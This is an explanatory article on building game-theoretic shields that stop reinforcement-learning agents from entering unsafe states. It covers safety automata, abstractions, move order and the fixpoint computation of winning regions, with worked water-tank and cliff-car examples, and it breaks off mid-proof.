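# Safety games for reinforcement-learning shields: winning regions, safe strategies and the cost of synthesis

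## What a shield is and why a game is used to build one

A shield is a component that stops a learning agent from taking actions that could lead to a forbidden state. For a program that flies a delivery drone, the forbidden state might be a collision with a building. Engineers compute the shield before the agent starts to learn, from a precise safety rule and a model of how the agent's surroundings can behave. One well-developed method, based on game theory, treats the surroundings as an opponent trying to bring about the forbidden state. It finds the situations from which the agent can avoid that state forever, whatever the opponent does, and allows only the actions that keep the agent in those situations.

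### Reinforcement learning and the trouble with penalties

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each time step, the agent observes the current state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number called the reward. Over many steps, the agent adjusts its policy, the rule that gives the action to take in each state, to collect more reward. Besides repeating what has worked so far, it has to explore, which means trying actions whose consequences it does not yet know.

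The standard model of this setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a set of states with one initial state, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward function. In the running example from the review *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025), the states are the cells of a map. The action "north" moves a drone one cell north with probability $p$, and with probability $1-p$ a southwest wind pushes it to the northeast instead. "Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the current state and action, not on the path that led there. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), this absence of memory simplifies the mathematics. The agent tries to maximise the expected return $r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$, where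 $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

Giving a negative reward for accidents is not enough to make such an agent safe. During training, an agent that starts with no knowledge of the environment has to have an accident to learn that the action was bad. After training, the policy may still risk a rare disaster because it maximises average reward. Suppose a delivery earns a reward of 1 and a crash carries a penalty of 1. A short route between two buildings has a 5% risk of a crash, while a safe detour takes twenty extra steps with a penalty of 0.01 each. The short route is worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 on average and the detour 1 − 0.20 = 0.80, so an agent that learns its task perfectly takes the short route. A crash penalty above 3 would reverse the choice, but the designer would need to know the 5% risk in advance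 to work that out.

Small experiments show both effects. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an agent that earned 1 for reaching a goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. Without a shield, its reward settled at a reasonable level, but it kept slipping into the lava throughout training. Könighofer and colleagues trained a drone on a windy map. Without a shield, it learned to take the shortest and narrowest path between the buildings, with a relatively high risk of hitting one. These are toy worlds, and a better penalty might have helped in either, but they show that an agent can score well and still behave unsafely.

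Other methods have the agent track a second quantity besides reward. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes constraints that designers write into the MDP itself, or into the policy's update rule, to steer learning away from unsafe behaviour. Like penalties, these constraints affect what the agent learns, whereas a shield acts directly on what it does. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a shield as a runtime module that modifies or rejects unsafe actions before they reach the environment. It may give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from (a pre-shield) or replace an unsafe action after the agent has chosen it (a post-shield).

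A shield that guarantees safety does so for the nearly random policy of the first hours of training as well as for the finished one, and it stays in place when training ends. Its rule concerns only accidents, not deliveries, so the designer can change the task without changing the shield, as long as the rule and the relevant dynamics stay the same. The guarantee depends on the model from which the engineers computed the shield, so it doesn't cover any way to crash that the model leaves out.

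### Which rules a shield can enforce

Computer scientists divide rules about a system's behaviour into two classes, which Lamport (1977) named safety and liveness in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*. A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a drone colliding with a building. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as the drone reaching its destination.

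What separates them is whether a finite stretch of behaviour can prove a violation. Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, made this exact. Take a run to be an infinite sequence of states, and a property $P$ to be the set of runs that satisfy it. Then $P$ is a safety property if every run $\sigma$ outside $P$ has a finite beginning that no continuation can repair:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\ \forall \beta:\ \sigma_i\beta \notin P,$$

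where $\sigma_i$ stands for the first $i$ states of the run and $\beta$ for any infinite continuation. For a liveness property the opposite holds: every finite beginning, however unpromising, has at least one continuation that satisfies $P$. A drone that has circled for an hour has not yet broken the rule that it must arrive eventually. Adding a deadline changes the class. "The drone arrives within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because after thirty minutes the violation is there for anyone to see.

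Shields mostly enforce safety properties, because there is always a last moment at which an intervention can still prevent a safety violation. Liveness properties may have no such moment, and Könighofer and colleagues point out that any intervention may then be premature, since the agent might have done the right thing by itself a little later. Shields can still help with requirements that combine safety and liveness. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a designer can split a requirement such as "arrive without a crash", have the shield prevent crashes and leave the arrival to learning.

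### Why the shield has to plan ahead

The last chance to prevent an accident can come long before the accident itself. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a car heading for a cliff. A simple filter might check one step ahead and veto any action that would put the car over the edge at that step. Far from the cliff, it lets the car accelerate at every step, because the car will still be on solid ground one step later. By the time the filter has an action to veto, the car is moving so fast that even braking would carry it over the edge, so no safe action is left.

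The mistake came earlier, when the car passed the last point at which its brakes could have stopped it in time, though nothing visible happened there. A filter that looked ten steps ahead would fail in the same way with a faster or heavier car, and nobody can say in general how many steps would be enough.

The theory distinguishes two kinds of bad state. A state is unsafe if the safety rule has already been broken, as when a car has gone over a cliff edge. A state is dangerous if the car is still on the ground but circumstances can force it over whatever the driver does. A shield has to keep the agent out of both kinds equally strictly, and it has to judge each action by everything that can follow from it, however far ahead.

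### Why the environment becomes an opponent

Whether the car can still stop depends on more than the driver, because the road may be dry or icy and a gust may push the car forward. A useful model therefore lists several possible outcomes for the same action, and an MDP gives each one a probability. For a shield with an absolute guarantee, the designer drops the probabilities and keeps the list. This turns the MDP into a two-player game in which the environment, as the second player, may pick any outcome the model allows after each of the agent's actions.

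Suppose the drone is now flying north beside a building while the wind blows from the southwest. The model allows a gust to push the drone into the wall, so the opponent may make that move, however rare such a gust is. The shield must therefore block "north" in that cell. If every other action there also lets some gust drive the drone into a wall, at once or later, the cell is dangerous and the drone should never have entered it.

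The game includes an opponent so that a computer can calculate whether the agent stays safe whatever happens, not because the wind is assumed to be malicious. If the agent has a strategy that defeats an opponent who always finds the worst move, that strategy is also safe against any mixture of weather, traffic and careless pilots, since anything they do is a move the opponent could have made.

One reason to set the probabilities aside is that the designer often has too little data to estimate them. Sometimes the environment also contains other agents whose behaviour has no stable frequencies. Finally, a shield meant to guarantee safety forever cannot ignore rare events. An event with a chance of one in ten thousand at each step, independently of the other steps, has about a 63% chance of occurring within ten thousand steps, and it becomes practically certain as the run continues.

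Könighofer and colleagues concede that the game view may be overly conservative because it treats likely and improbable events alike. It can rule out a route that any sensible pilot would take. In some environments the opponent wins from every state, so no shield with an absolute guarantee exists. Probabilistic shields address such cases by accepting a small, stated risk.

### Where the method comes from

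Controllers that can only forbid actions are older than their use in machine learning. Ramadge and Wonham (1987), in *Supervisory Control of a Class of Discrete Event Processes*, studied them for systems that move from one discrete event to the next, such as production lines. As *Supervisory control of discrete-event systems* (Wonham, Cai and Rudie, 2018) explains, the engineer models the plant as a finite-state machine and divides its events into controllable ones, which a supervisor can prevent, and uncontrollable ones, which it cannot. The supervisor disables some of the controllable events to keep the plant within a specification. Since disabling all of them would often satisfy the specification, the goal is to find the supervisor that leaves the plant the most freedom. This supervisor is unique when it can observe every event. The uncontrollable events correspond to the opponent's moves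 in a safety game, and the requirement to leave the most freedom corresponds to minimal interference in shields.

The name "shield" comes from hardware. *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) addressed circuits that are too complex to prove correct. It proposed attaching a small component that monitors the circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when it would break one of a few critical rules. Its example is a traffic-light controller where a highway meets a farm road. The two roads must never have green together, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not pass from one road to the other without a phase in which both are red. A shield that kept both lights red forever would obey all three rules but be useless, so the shield must also deviate from the original design as little as possible. Earlier techniques for enforcing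 rules on running programs halted the program or held back its output until it had proved harmless. A traffic light has to show something at every instant, so Bloem and colleagues solved safety games to obtain a shield that acts without delay and without knowledge of future inputs.

Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning in a paper at the 2018 AAAI conference. The 2015 shield needed only the rules, but a shield for a learning agent also needs information about how the environment responds to the agent's actions, such as how quickly a car can slow down. Their construction therefore adds a coarse model of the environment.

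Fulton and Platzer (2018) independently developed a related method, which they presented at the same conference in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods*. It uses a theorem prover, KeYmaera X, instead of a game. The prover proves that a set of control actions is safe for a model written in differential equations, so the engineer does not have to divide continuous motion into a finite number of states. The agent then learns within that set while a monitor checks that the world matches the model. When the two differ, the agent may try actions outside the verified set, and the proof no longer covers its behavior.

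The review by Könighofer and colleagues appeared in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2025. Könighofer and Bloem also co-wrote the 2015 and 2018 papers, so the review is an insider's account. Its history differs slightly from the usual one. It credits the first shields for reinforcement learning to a 2017 journal article with Könighofer as first author, and it does not list the AAAI paper, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* cites for the idea.

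### The construction in outline

An engineer begins with a safety rule and an abstraction, a finite model that includes every behaviour the real environment can show and may include more. A program translates the rule into a finite-state machine that detects violations, and combines it with the abstraction into a safety game, a two-player game on a graph that the agent wins if the play never visits an unsafe state. A solver marks the unsafe states, then repeatedly marks every state from which the environment can force the play into a marked state, until it finds no more. The unmarked states form the winning region, $W$. In each of these states, the agent has at least one action that keeps the play inside $W$ whatever the environment does. The list of all such actions for each state is a strategy for staying safe for ever. The shield stores this strategy, tracks the game's current state while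 the agent runs, and allows only the actions listed for that state.

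## Building the game from a safety rule and a model of the environment

Alshiekh and colleagues build the game by writing the safety rule and the abstraction as two finite-state machines and combining them into one. Their worked example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 1 and 2 litres flow in each second while the inflow valve is open, and none while it is closed. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second. A heater keeps the water warm, and its energy use depends on the water level in a way not known in advance, so the agent has to learn when to open the valve. The tank must never overflow or run dry, whatever the agent learns. Each valve setting must also last at least three seconds, because rapid switching wears the valve out.

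### Writing the rule in temporal logic

Engineers often write such rules in linear temporal logic (LTL), a notation for statements about sequences of time steps. An ordinary statement such as "open" is true or false at a single step. LTL adds operators that refer to other steps, and the tank needs only two of them. The operator $X$ ("next") looks one step ahead, so $X\,\text{open}$ is true now if the valve is open at the next step. The operator $G$ ("always") covers the present step and all later ones. With one step per second, the tank's rule has four parts:

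$$
\begin{aligned}
& G(\text{level} > 0)\ \wedge\ G(\text{level} < 100)\\
\wedge\ & G\big((\text{open} \wedge X\,\text{close}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{close} \wedge XXX\,\text{close})\big)\\
\wedge\ & G\big((\text{close} \wedge X\,\text{open}) \rightarrow (XX\,\text{open} \wedge XXX\,\text{open})\big)
\end{aligned}
$$

The first line keeps the tank from running dry or overflowing. The second line requires a valve that is open now and closed at the next step to also be closed two and three steps from now, so that it stays closed for at least three seconds. The third line sets the same requirement for opening.

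LTL can also express liveness, using an operator for "eventually". A university lecture by Alechina and Logan, *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, describes a restricted form that excludes liveness. Its formulas can use "and", "or", $X$ and $G$, but can apply "not" only to basic statements. Any violation of such a formula shows up after finitely many steps, so it always expresses a safety property. The tank's rule fits this form once each "if … then" is rewritten as "not … or".

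### From the formula to a safety automaton

A safety automaton can check the rule one step at a time while the tank is running, which is awkward to do with a formula about an infinite future. It is a finite-state machine $(Q, q_0, \Sigma, \delta, F)$ with a set of states $Q$, an initial state $q_0$, an alphabet $\Sigma$ of possible inputs at each step, a transition function $\delta$ and a set $F$ of safe states. At each step it reads a pair $(l, a)$, where $l$ is a label for what the sensors show and $a$ is the agent's action, and moves from its current state $q$ to $\delta(q, (l, a))$. A run obeys the rule exactly when the automaton never leaves $F$. Alechina and Logan cite a 2001 result by Kupferman and Vardi that every safety formula in LTL has such an automaton, though it can be far larger than the formula.

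For the valve, the automaton only has to track how long the current setting has lasted, and it can stop counting at three seconds, so six safe states are enough. Each state's name in this table gives the setting, open (O) or closed (C), and the number of seconds so far.

| State | Valve so far | If the agent opens | If the agent closes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | closed for three seconds or more | O1 | C3 |
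| O1 | open for one second | O2 | error |
| O2 | open for two seconds | O3 | error |
| O3 | open for three seconds or more | O3 | C1 |
| C1 | closed for one second | error | C2 |
| C2 | closed for two seconds | error | C3 |

The agent has a free choice only in C3 and O3. Three labels represent the water level in this automaton: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres. The first and last lead to the error state from every state. The automaton is therefore slightly stricter than the formula, which would still accept half a litre.

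Many rules need a simpler automaton than this. "Never hit a wall" concerns only the present moment, so its automaton has one safe state and an error state. In another experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, a robot on a grid must not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps, so the automaton, like the earlier one, has to count.

### The abstraction

The rule automaton does not model physics, so it does not rule out the water rising by 40 litres in a second with the valve closed. The abstraction supplies the physical constraints. It is also a safety automaton, $(Q_M, q_{0,M}, \Sigma, \delta_M, F_M)$, and reads the same pairs of labels and actions, but its safe states have a different meaning. It stays in $F_M$ as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, and otherwise enters an error state of its own.

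An observer function $f: S \to L$ maps each state of the real environment, modelled as an MDP, to a label. An automaton is an abstraction of the MDP if it stays in $F_M$ on the labels and actions of every run the MDP can produce.

The observer function lets the engineer discard information irrelevant to safety. For a drone, Könighofer and colleagues give temperature and the delivery address as examples. ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, had to keep two robots in a corridor from colliding, so they dropped the robots' positions and used only the distance between them as the label. The shield can also use different information than the agent. When Alshiekh and colleagues shielded an agent playing the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*, the agent received only screen images, while the shield received the submarine's depth, its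 oxygen and the number of rescued divers directly from the emulator.

For the tank, Alshiekh and colleagues divide the water level into 100 one-litre bands, each a state of the abstraction. The flow rates determine the transitions. With the valve open, the level may stay the same (1 litre in, 1 litre out) or rise by up to 2 litres (2 in, none out). A tank in band $k$, with at least $k$ and less than $k+1$ litres, can therefore be in band $k$, $k+1$ or $k+2$ a second later. With the valve closed, the level may stay the same or fall by up to a litre, so the tank can be in band $k$ or $k-1$. Any other observation takes the abstraction to its error state.

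Distances and speeds are continuous too, and engineers usually divide them up in the same way. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (2024) describes the common method, in which a grid of rectangular cells covers an infinite state space and each cell becomes one state of a finite game. In *Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation*, Cano Córdoba, Palmisano and colleagues (2023) modelled two cars approaching an intersection in the CARLA driving simulator. They recorded each car's distance to the crossing in increments of 2 metres and its speed in increments of 1 metre per second, and each step of the game lasted half a second.

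An abstraction may include behaviour that the real environment never shows, though the extra moves this gives the opponent may lead the shield to block some harmless actions. It must not leave out real behaviour, because a strategy that beats an opponent with too few moves may fail in reality. Cano Córdoba and colleagues therefore deliberately overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking power. Rounding errors still occasionally took their game into states for which the strategy contained no action, but no violation followed.

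It is easy to leave something out of the abstraction by accident. In their summary of the tank example, Alechina and Logan write that an open valve raises the level by between 1 and 2 litres per second. An engineer who built the abstraction from this sentence would omit the outflow, so the model would exclude an ordinary second in which 1 litre flows in, 1 litre flows out and the level stays the same.

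The shield uses only the abstract state, so it could offer an action that is unavailable in the real one. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) prevents this by requiring each real state and its abstract counterpart to have the same actions. The paper combines a finite abstraction with an automaton for rule violations in a setting with uncertain probabilities.

### Joining the two automata

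The game runs both automata side by side on the same labels and actions. In the definition by Alshiekh and colleagues, a game state is a pair made up of a rule state and a model state:

$$
G = Q \times Q_M, \qquad g_0 = (q_0, q_{0,M}).
$$

In each round the environment picks a label $l$ from $L$ and the agent picks an action $a$ from $A$. Each automaton then takes its own step:

$$
\delta_G\big((q, q_M), l, a\big) = \big(\delta(q, (l,a)),\ \delta_M(q_M, (l,a))\big).
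$$

Suppose the valve has been open for a while and the tank holds between 50 and 51 litres, so the game is in state (O3, 50). If the agent closes the valve and the environment lowers the level by one band, the game moves to (C1, 49). Opening the valve again immediately would break the three-second rule.

The agent wins a play if every state in it belongs to the safe set

$$
F_G = (F \times Q_M)\ \cup\ \big(Q \times (Q_M \setminus F_M)\big).
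$$

The first part contains the states where the rule has not been broken. The second contains the states where the environment has done something the model excludes, and these count as safe even if the rule has been broken. Without the second part, the environment could win in one move from 50 litres by picking a level above 99, since it may pick any label. Under the definition of $F_G$, such a jump breaks the rule and the model at the same step, so the agent wins.

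Neither outcome can be undone, so Alshiekh and colleagues merge the states for each one into a sink, a state that a play never leaves. If the rule is broken while the model still holds, the play enters the error state and the agent loses. The agent wins if the environment departs from the model first, which takes the play into what they call the paradise state.

They also assume that every safe state of the abstraction has at least one continuation that stays in $F_M$ forever. Without this assumption, the environment could move the play to a state with no such continuation and break the rule before the model rejected the run, so the agent would lose to a sequence of events that cannot occur.

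Alechina and Logan call the decision to count these cases as safe a "debatable choice". The paradise state makes sense while solving the game, since nobody can plan for events outside the model. In operation, however, the shield allows every action there, so it stops protecting the agent just when its model has turned out to be wrong. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues leave the second part out of their safe set, so their game makes sense only if the environment is restricted to labels that the model allows. This restriction leads to the same strategy as long as the model is right, but it does not specify what the shield should do when an excluded label occurs.

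Alshiekh and colleagues report 602 states for the tank game. This matches their drawings of the two automata, which show six valve states and 100 water levels besides the error states, giving $6 \times 100 + 2 = 602$. Their text says that the error state comes from merging $F \times Q_M$, but this must be a mistake, since the rule has not been broken in those states. The total includes 12 pairs that combine a valve state with the lowest or highest water level. These pairs never occur in a play that starts elsewhere, because the rule automaton goes to its error state as soon as the water reaches either level.

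A computer has to solve the finished game to find the water levels at which the agent must stop opening or closing the valve.

### Turning an MDP into a game

If the engineer already has a complete MDP of the environment, dropping its probabilities gives a game directly. In the drone grid of Könighofer and colleagues, the columns have numbers and the rows have letters. Once the agent has picked "north" in cell 3A, the environment picks either 3B or, if it lets the wind catch the drone, 4B. In general, after action $a$ in state $s$, the environment may choose any state in the set

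$$
\{\, s' : \mathcal{P}(s,a,s') > 0 \,\}.
$$

The game depends only on which outcomes have nonzero probability, so the list of those outcomes has to be complete. If someone estimates the probabilities from flight records and enters zero for a gust that never occurred in them, the opponent loses that move.

Cells that contain buildings are unsafe states from the start, so the collision rule needs no separate automaton. For a rule that depends on what happened earlier, such as the rule that the drone must arrive within 30 minutes, the engineer combines the MDP with an automaton. In this case the automaton counts minutes, so each game state consists of a cell and the time elapsed. The game has no paradise state, because the environment can choose only among the listed outcomes.

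Some software stores such games in a form where each state belongs to one player, who makes the next move. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* uses games of this kind. To put the drone's game in this form, the engineer adds an intermediate state for each combination of cell and action, such as "in 3A, north chosen", in which the environment moves. The environment's moves may also need names. *Towards Responsible AI* points out that every state can reuse the same names, so the game needs only as many as the largest number of outcomes in any one state, which is two for the drone.

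### Who moves first

In the drone's game the agent moves first, whereas in the formal definition by Alshiekh and colleagues the environment does. The order can decide who wins. For example, a car is on a two-lane road where an obstacle will block one lane. The agent chooses the car's lane, the environment chooses the obstacle's lane, and the car crashes if they match.

| | Obstacle on the left | Obstacle on the right |
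|---|---|---|
| **Car on the left** | crash | safe |
| **Car on the right** | safe | crash |

If the environment moves first, the agent sees the obstacle and takes the other lane, so it can always avoid a crash. If the agent has to choose first, the environment puts the obstacle in whichever lane the agent has taken, and the agent always loses. The two games have the same states, the same moves and the same safety rule. In logical notation they differ only in the order of the quantifiers:

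$$
\forall l\ \exists a:\ a \neq l \quad \text{(true)}, \qquad\qquad \exists a\ \forall l:\ a \neq l \quad \text{(false)}.
$$

An agent that can win when it moves first can also win when it moves second, since it can ignore the environment's move. The reverse does not hold, so an engineer who is unsure of the order can safely assume that the agent moves first, though this makes the shield more restrictive.

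Which player should move first depends on what the environment's move represents. If it represents something the sensors report before the agent has to act, such as the position of another car, the environment moves first. If it represents the outcome of the agent's action, as when a gust catches the drone in flight, the agent moves first.

The water tank example mixes up the two orders of play. In the formal definition, the environment picks its label first, but the drawings pair each valve setting with the water level that results from it. For instance, they pair closing the valve at 3 to 4 litres with a fall to between 2 and 3. If the environment had to pick the new level first, the agent could cheat by closing the valve whenever the environment picked a rise. The model excludes a rise with the valve closed, so the play would go straight to the paradise state. Alshiekh and colleagues clearly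 don't intend this, because they explain that the shield allows an action only if it leads to a winning state whatever the next observation is. The tank game therefore makes sense only if the agent moves first, as it does in Alechina and Logan's version of the construction.

Reports from real sensors also arrive late. With a delay of $k$ steps, the shield must check the current action using only the state from $k$ steps ago. Cano Córdoba and colleagues give the example of a car that detects a pedestrian and must choose an action that is safe for every place the pedestrian could have reached in the meantime. In the two-lane game, a one-step delay would leave the agent as badly off as having to choose first.

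The agent knows which actions it has taken since the last report, which narrows down where it can be now. *Towards Responsible AI* cites a proof by Chen and colleagues that a game with delayed observations is equivalent to an ordinary game whose states also record the agent's last $k$ actions. The same solution methods therefore apply, but to a larger game. When Cano Córdoba and colleagues tested such shields at the simulated intersection, longer delays made the shield brake earlier and intervene for longer. The shield also switched on and off several times during one approach, because the other car often did not take the worst-case action the shield had prepared for.

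## Computing the winning region

The winning region $W$ contains every state from which the agent can stay safe forever. Solvers find it by calculating what the agent can guarantee for a single step and repeating the calculation until the result stops changing, because they cannot test every strategy over an infinite future.

A game about a car near a cliff is small enough to solve by hand. The car's distance $d$ from the edge runs from 1 to 10 and its speed $v$ from 0 to 3. At each step the agent changes the speed by −1, 0 or 1, keeping it between 0 and 3. The car then moves towards the edge by its new speed. If it is moving, the environment may make it slip one unit further. A distance of 0 or less is unsafe, because the car has gone over the edge. That leaves 40 safe states, written $(d, v)$.

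### Controlling the next step

The controllable predecessor of a set of states $X$, written $\mathrm{CPre}(X)$, is the set of states from which the agent can make sure that the next state is in $X$. Its exact definition depends on who moves first. If the agent does, one action has to work against every reply:

$$
\mathrm{CPre}(X) = \{\, g \in G : \exists a \in A\ \ \forall l \in L:\ \delta_G(g, l, a) \in X \,\}.
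$$

As before, $G$ is the set of game states, $A$ contains the agent's actions, $L$ contains the environment's moves, and $\delta_G$ gives the next state. If the environment moves first, the agent sees the move and may answer each one with a different action:

$$
\mathrm{CPre}(X) = \{\, g \in G : \forall l \in L\ \ \exists a \in A:\ \delta_G(g, l, a) \in X \,\}.
$$

On the two-lane road, where the car must avoid the obstacle's lane, let $X$ be the set of outcomes without a crash. The starting state then belongs to $\mathrm{CPre}(X)$ if the environment moves first, but not if the agent does.

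In the car game, the agent moves first. Let $X$ be the 40 safe states. From $(2, 2)$, the most cautious action is to brake to speed 1, but a slip then carries the car 2 units, over the edge. So $(2, 2)$ is not in $\mathrm{CPre}(X)$. The state $(5, 3)$ is in $\mathrm{CPre}(X)$ because the car moves at most 3 units after braking to speed 2.

*The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (Colcombet, Fijalkow and colleagues, 2021) uses games in which each state belongs to one player, so a single rule covers both orders of play. $\mathrm{CPre}(X)$ contains every agent state with at least one move into $X$ and every environment state whose moves all lead into $X$.

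Labels that the model excludes lead to the paradise state, which the algorithm below never removes, so they cannot make a state count as dangerous.

Every version of $\mathrm{CPre}$ is monotone. If $X$ is contained in $Y$, then $\mathrm{CPre}(X)$ is contained in $\mathrm{CPre}(Y)$, because an action that leads into $X$ also leads into $Y$. The proofs below rely on this.

### The largest set the agent can hold

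Suppose a set $X$ contains only safe states and satisfies $X \subseteq \mathrm{CPre}(X)$. From any state in $X$, the agent can keep the next state in $X$, so it can stay there forever. In the textbook *Games on Graphs*, Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues (2023) call a set with this property a trap, since the opponent cannot force the play out of it. Könighofer and colleagues call it inductive.

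A game can have many such sets, including the empty set. In the car game, the ten states with speed 0 also form such a set, because a parked car can stay parked. A shield built from these states would be safe but would never let the car move.

The winning region is the largest of these sets:

$$
W = \text{the largest } X \subseteq F_G \text{ with } X \subseteq \mathrm{CPre}(X),
$$

where $F_G$ is the set of safe states. A largest one always exists. If two sets satisfy the condition, so does their union, because the agent can keep using whichever action worked in the original set. The union of all the sets that satisfy the condition is therefore itself one of them, and it contains all the others.

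This definition does not involve strategies or infinite plays, so we still have to show that it gives the states from which the agent can stay safe forever.

### Shrinking the safe set

The algorithm starts with all the safe states and throws out those from which the agent cannot guarantee to remain in the current set:

$$
X_0 = F_G, \qquad X_{i+1} = F_G \cap \mathrm{CPre}(X_i).
$$

It stops when a round removes nothing, that is, when $X_{i+1} = X_i$.

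In the first round of the car game, the algorithm removes the five states from which a slip can take the car over the edge whatever the agent does. At speed 2 the agent can brake to 1, but the car can then move up to 2 units, so distances 1 and 2 are removed. At speed 3 it can brake to 2, but the car can then move up to 3 units, so distances 1, 2 and 3 are removed. At speeds 0 and 1 the agent can stop the car at once, so no states are removed.

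The second round only needs to consider the effect of those five removals. From $(4, 3)$, braking to speed 2 takes the car to $(2, 2)$ or, with a slip, to $(1, 2)$, both of which the algorithm has already removed. Keeping speed 3 is worse, since a slip takes the car over the edge. From $(5, 3)$, braking leads to $(3, 2)$ on a dry road but to $(2, 2)$ after a slip, and keeping speed 3 leads to $(2, 3)$ or $(1, 3)$. The second round therefore removes $(4, 3)$ and $(5, 3)$.

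From $(6, 3)$, braking leads to $(4, 2)$ or $(3, 2)$, and both are still in the set. The third round removes nothing, so the algorithm stops with 33 of the 40 states left. Each number in this table is the round in which the algorithm removed that state, and $W$ marks the states that remain.

| Speed | $d=1$ | $d=2$ | $d=3$ | $d=4$ | $d=5$ | $d=6$ to $10$ | Least safe distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
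| 0 | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ | 1 |
| 1 | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ | $W$ | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | $W$ | 6 |

One unit of distance can determine whether the car stops in time. If the agent brakes at every step from $(6, 3)$ and the car slips each time, the car passes through $(3, 2)$ and $(1, 1)$ and stops one unit from the edge. From $(5, 3)$, the same braking and slips take it to $(2, 2)$ and then over the edge.

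A filter that checked only one step ahead would accept $(5, 3)$. On a longer road with a higher top speed, the least safe distance at speed $v$ would be $v(v+1)/2$ for $v \geq 1$, and the algorithm would need $v-1$ rounds to remove every dangerous state at that speed. A car with a top speed of 12 would need eleven rounds. The engineer does not need to know this number in advance, because the algorithm stops when a round changes nothing.

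If the model has no slips, the same calculation gives minimum safe distances of 1, 1, 2 and 4 for the four speeds, and $W$ grows to 36 states with the addition of $(2, 2)$, $(4, 3)$ and $(5, 3)$. Leaving ice out of the model would therefore put three states in the winning region from which a real car can slide over the cliff whatever the agent does.

In this game, the order of moves does not affect $W$. Braking as hard as possible is the agent's best move whether the environment chooses a slip or a dry road, so seeing the environment's move first gives the agent no extra safe states.

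### Growing the dangerous set

The same computation can run in the opposite direction, starting from the unsafe states and working backwards. It needs the states from which the environment can force the play into a given set $D$. *Looking at Mean-Payoff through Foggy Windows* (2015) calls them the uncontrollable predecessors of $D$. When the agent moves first, they are

$$
\mathrm{UPre}(D) = \{\, g \in G : \forall a \in A\ \ \exists l \in L:\ \delta_G(g, l, a) \in D \,\}.
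$$

The algorithm marks the unsafe states and then keeps adding uncontrollable predecessors until it finds no more:

$$
D_0 = G \setminus F_G, \qquad D_{i+1} = D_0 \cup \mathrm{UPre}(D_i).
$$

No action works against every reply exactly when every action fails against some reply, so a state is outside $\mathrm{CPre}(X)$ exactly when it is in $\mathrm{UPre}(G \setminus X)$. After every round, $D_i is therefore the complement of $X_i$, so the algorithms classify states the same way and differ only in which set they store. In the environment-first version, the quantifiers in $\mathrm{UPre}$ change places too, and the argument is the same. Game theorists call the final marked set the environment's attractor of the unsafe states.

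Könighofer and colleagues apply the backward version to a map in which a drone flies near buildings. Cell 4A is dangerous because the wind can carry the drone into the building at 5B after either a "north" or an "east" action. The map shows three layers of dangerous cells, from which the environment can force a collision in one, two and three steps respectively.

*Synthesising Succinct Strategies in Safety Games* (Geeraerts, Goossens and Stainer, 2014) illustrates the method with a variant of Nim. Two players, the agent and the environment, take turns putting one or two balls from a heap of eight into an urn, and whoever puts in the last ball loses. If the urn holds seven balls on the agent's turn, the agent must put in the last one. If it holds four, the agent must leave five or six, and the environment can then bring the number to seven. Continuing backwards in this way shows that the agent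 loses if it has to move when the urn holds one, four or seven balls, so it can win from an empty urn by always leaving the environment one of those numbers.

### Why the algorithm stops

In the sequence $X_0, X_1, X_2, \dots$, the set $X_1$ is contained in $X_0$ by definition, and each later set is contained in the one before it because $\mathrm{CPre}$ is monotone. Every round except the last removes at least one state, so in a finite game the algorithm must reach a round that removes nothing. Later rounds would repeat the same calculation and give the same set.

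If a game has infinitely many states, the computation may never end. For example, suppose a car without brakes rolls one unit towards a cliff at every step and may start at any whole-number distance from it. The first round removes distance 1, the second removes distance 2, and so on forever, even though $W$ is empty. *GenSys* (2021) and *Towards Efficient Controller Synthesis Techniques for Logical LTL Games* (2023) run this algorithm on infinite games by storing each set as a logical formula. Both guarantee the winning region only if the computation ends.

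Even after infinitely many rounds, states outside $W$ can remain. Suppose the agent can choose the brakeless car's starting distance from the cliff, however large. For any number of rounds, some distance keeps the car on the road that long, so no round removes the state in which the agent makes this choice. But the car eventually goes over the cliff from every distance, so this state is not in $W$. According to *Minkowski games* (2016), which studies games with possibly infinite sets of moves, $W$ is still the largest set that the agent can stay in forever. If the agent has only finitely many actions, the states that survive every round are exactly those in $W$. An abstraction with finitely many states avoids both difficulties.

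### Why the result is correct

Let $X_n$ be the set the algorithm stops with, so that $X_n = F_G \cap \mathrm{CPre}(X_n)$. We must prove that $X_n$ is the set $W$ defined above, that the agent can stay safe from every state in $X_n$, and that the environment can force a violation from every state outside it.

By its construction, $X_n$ contains only safe states and satisfies $X_n \subseteq \mathrm{CPre}(X_n)$. To see that it is the largest such set, take any other set $Y$ of safe states with $Y \subseteq \mathrm{CPre}(Y)$. At the start, $Y$ is contained in $X_0$. If it is contained in $X_i$, then monotonicity gives

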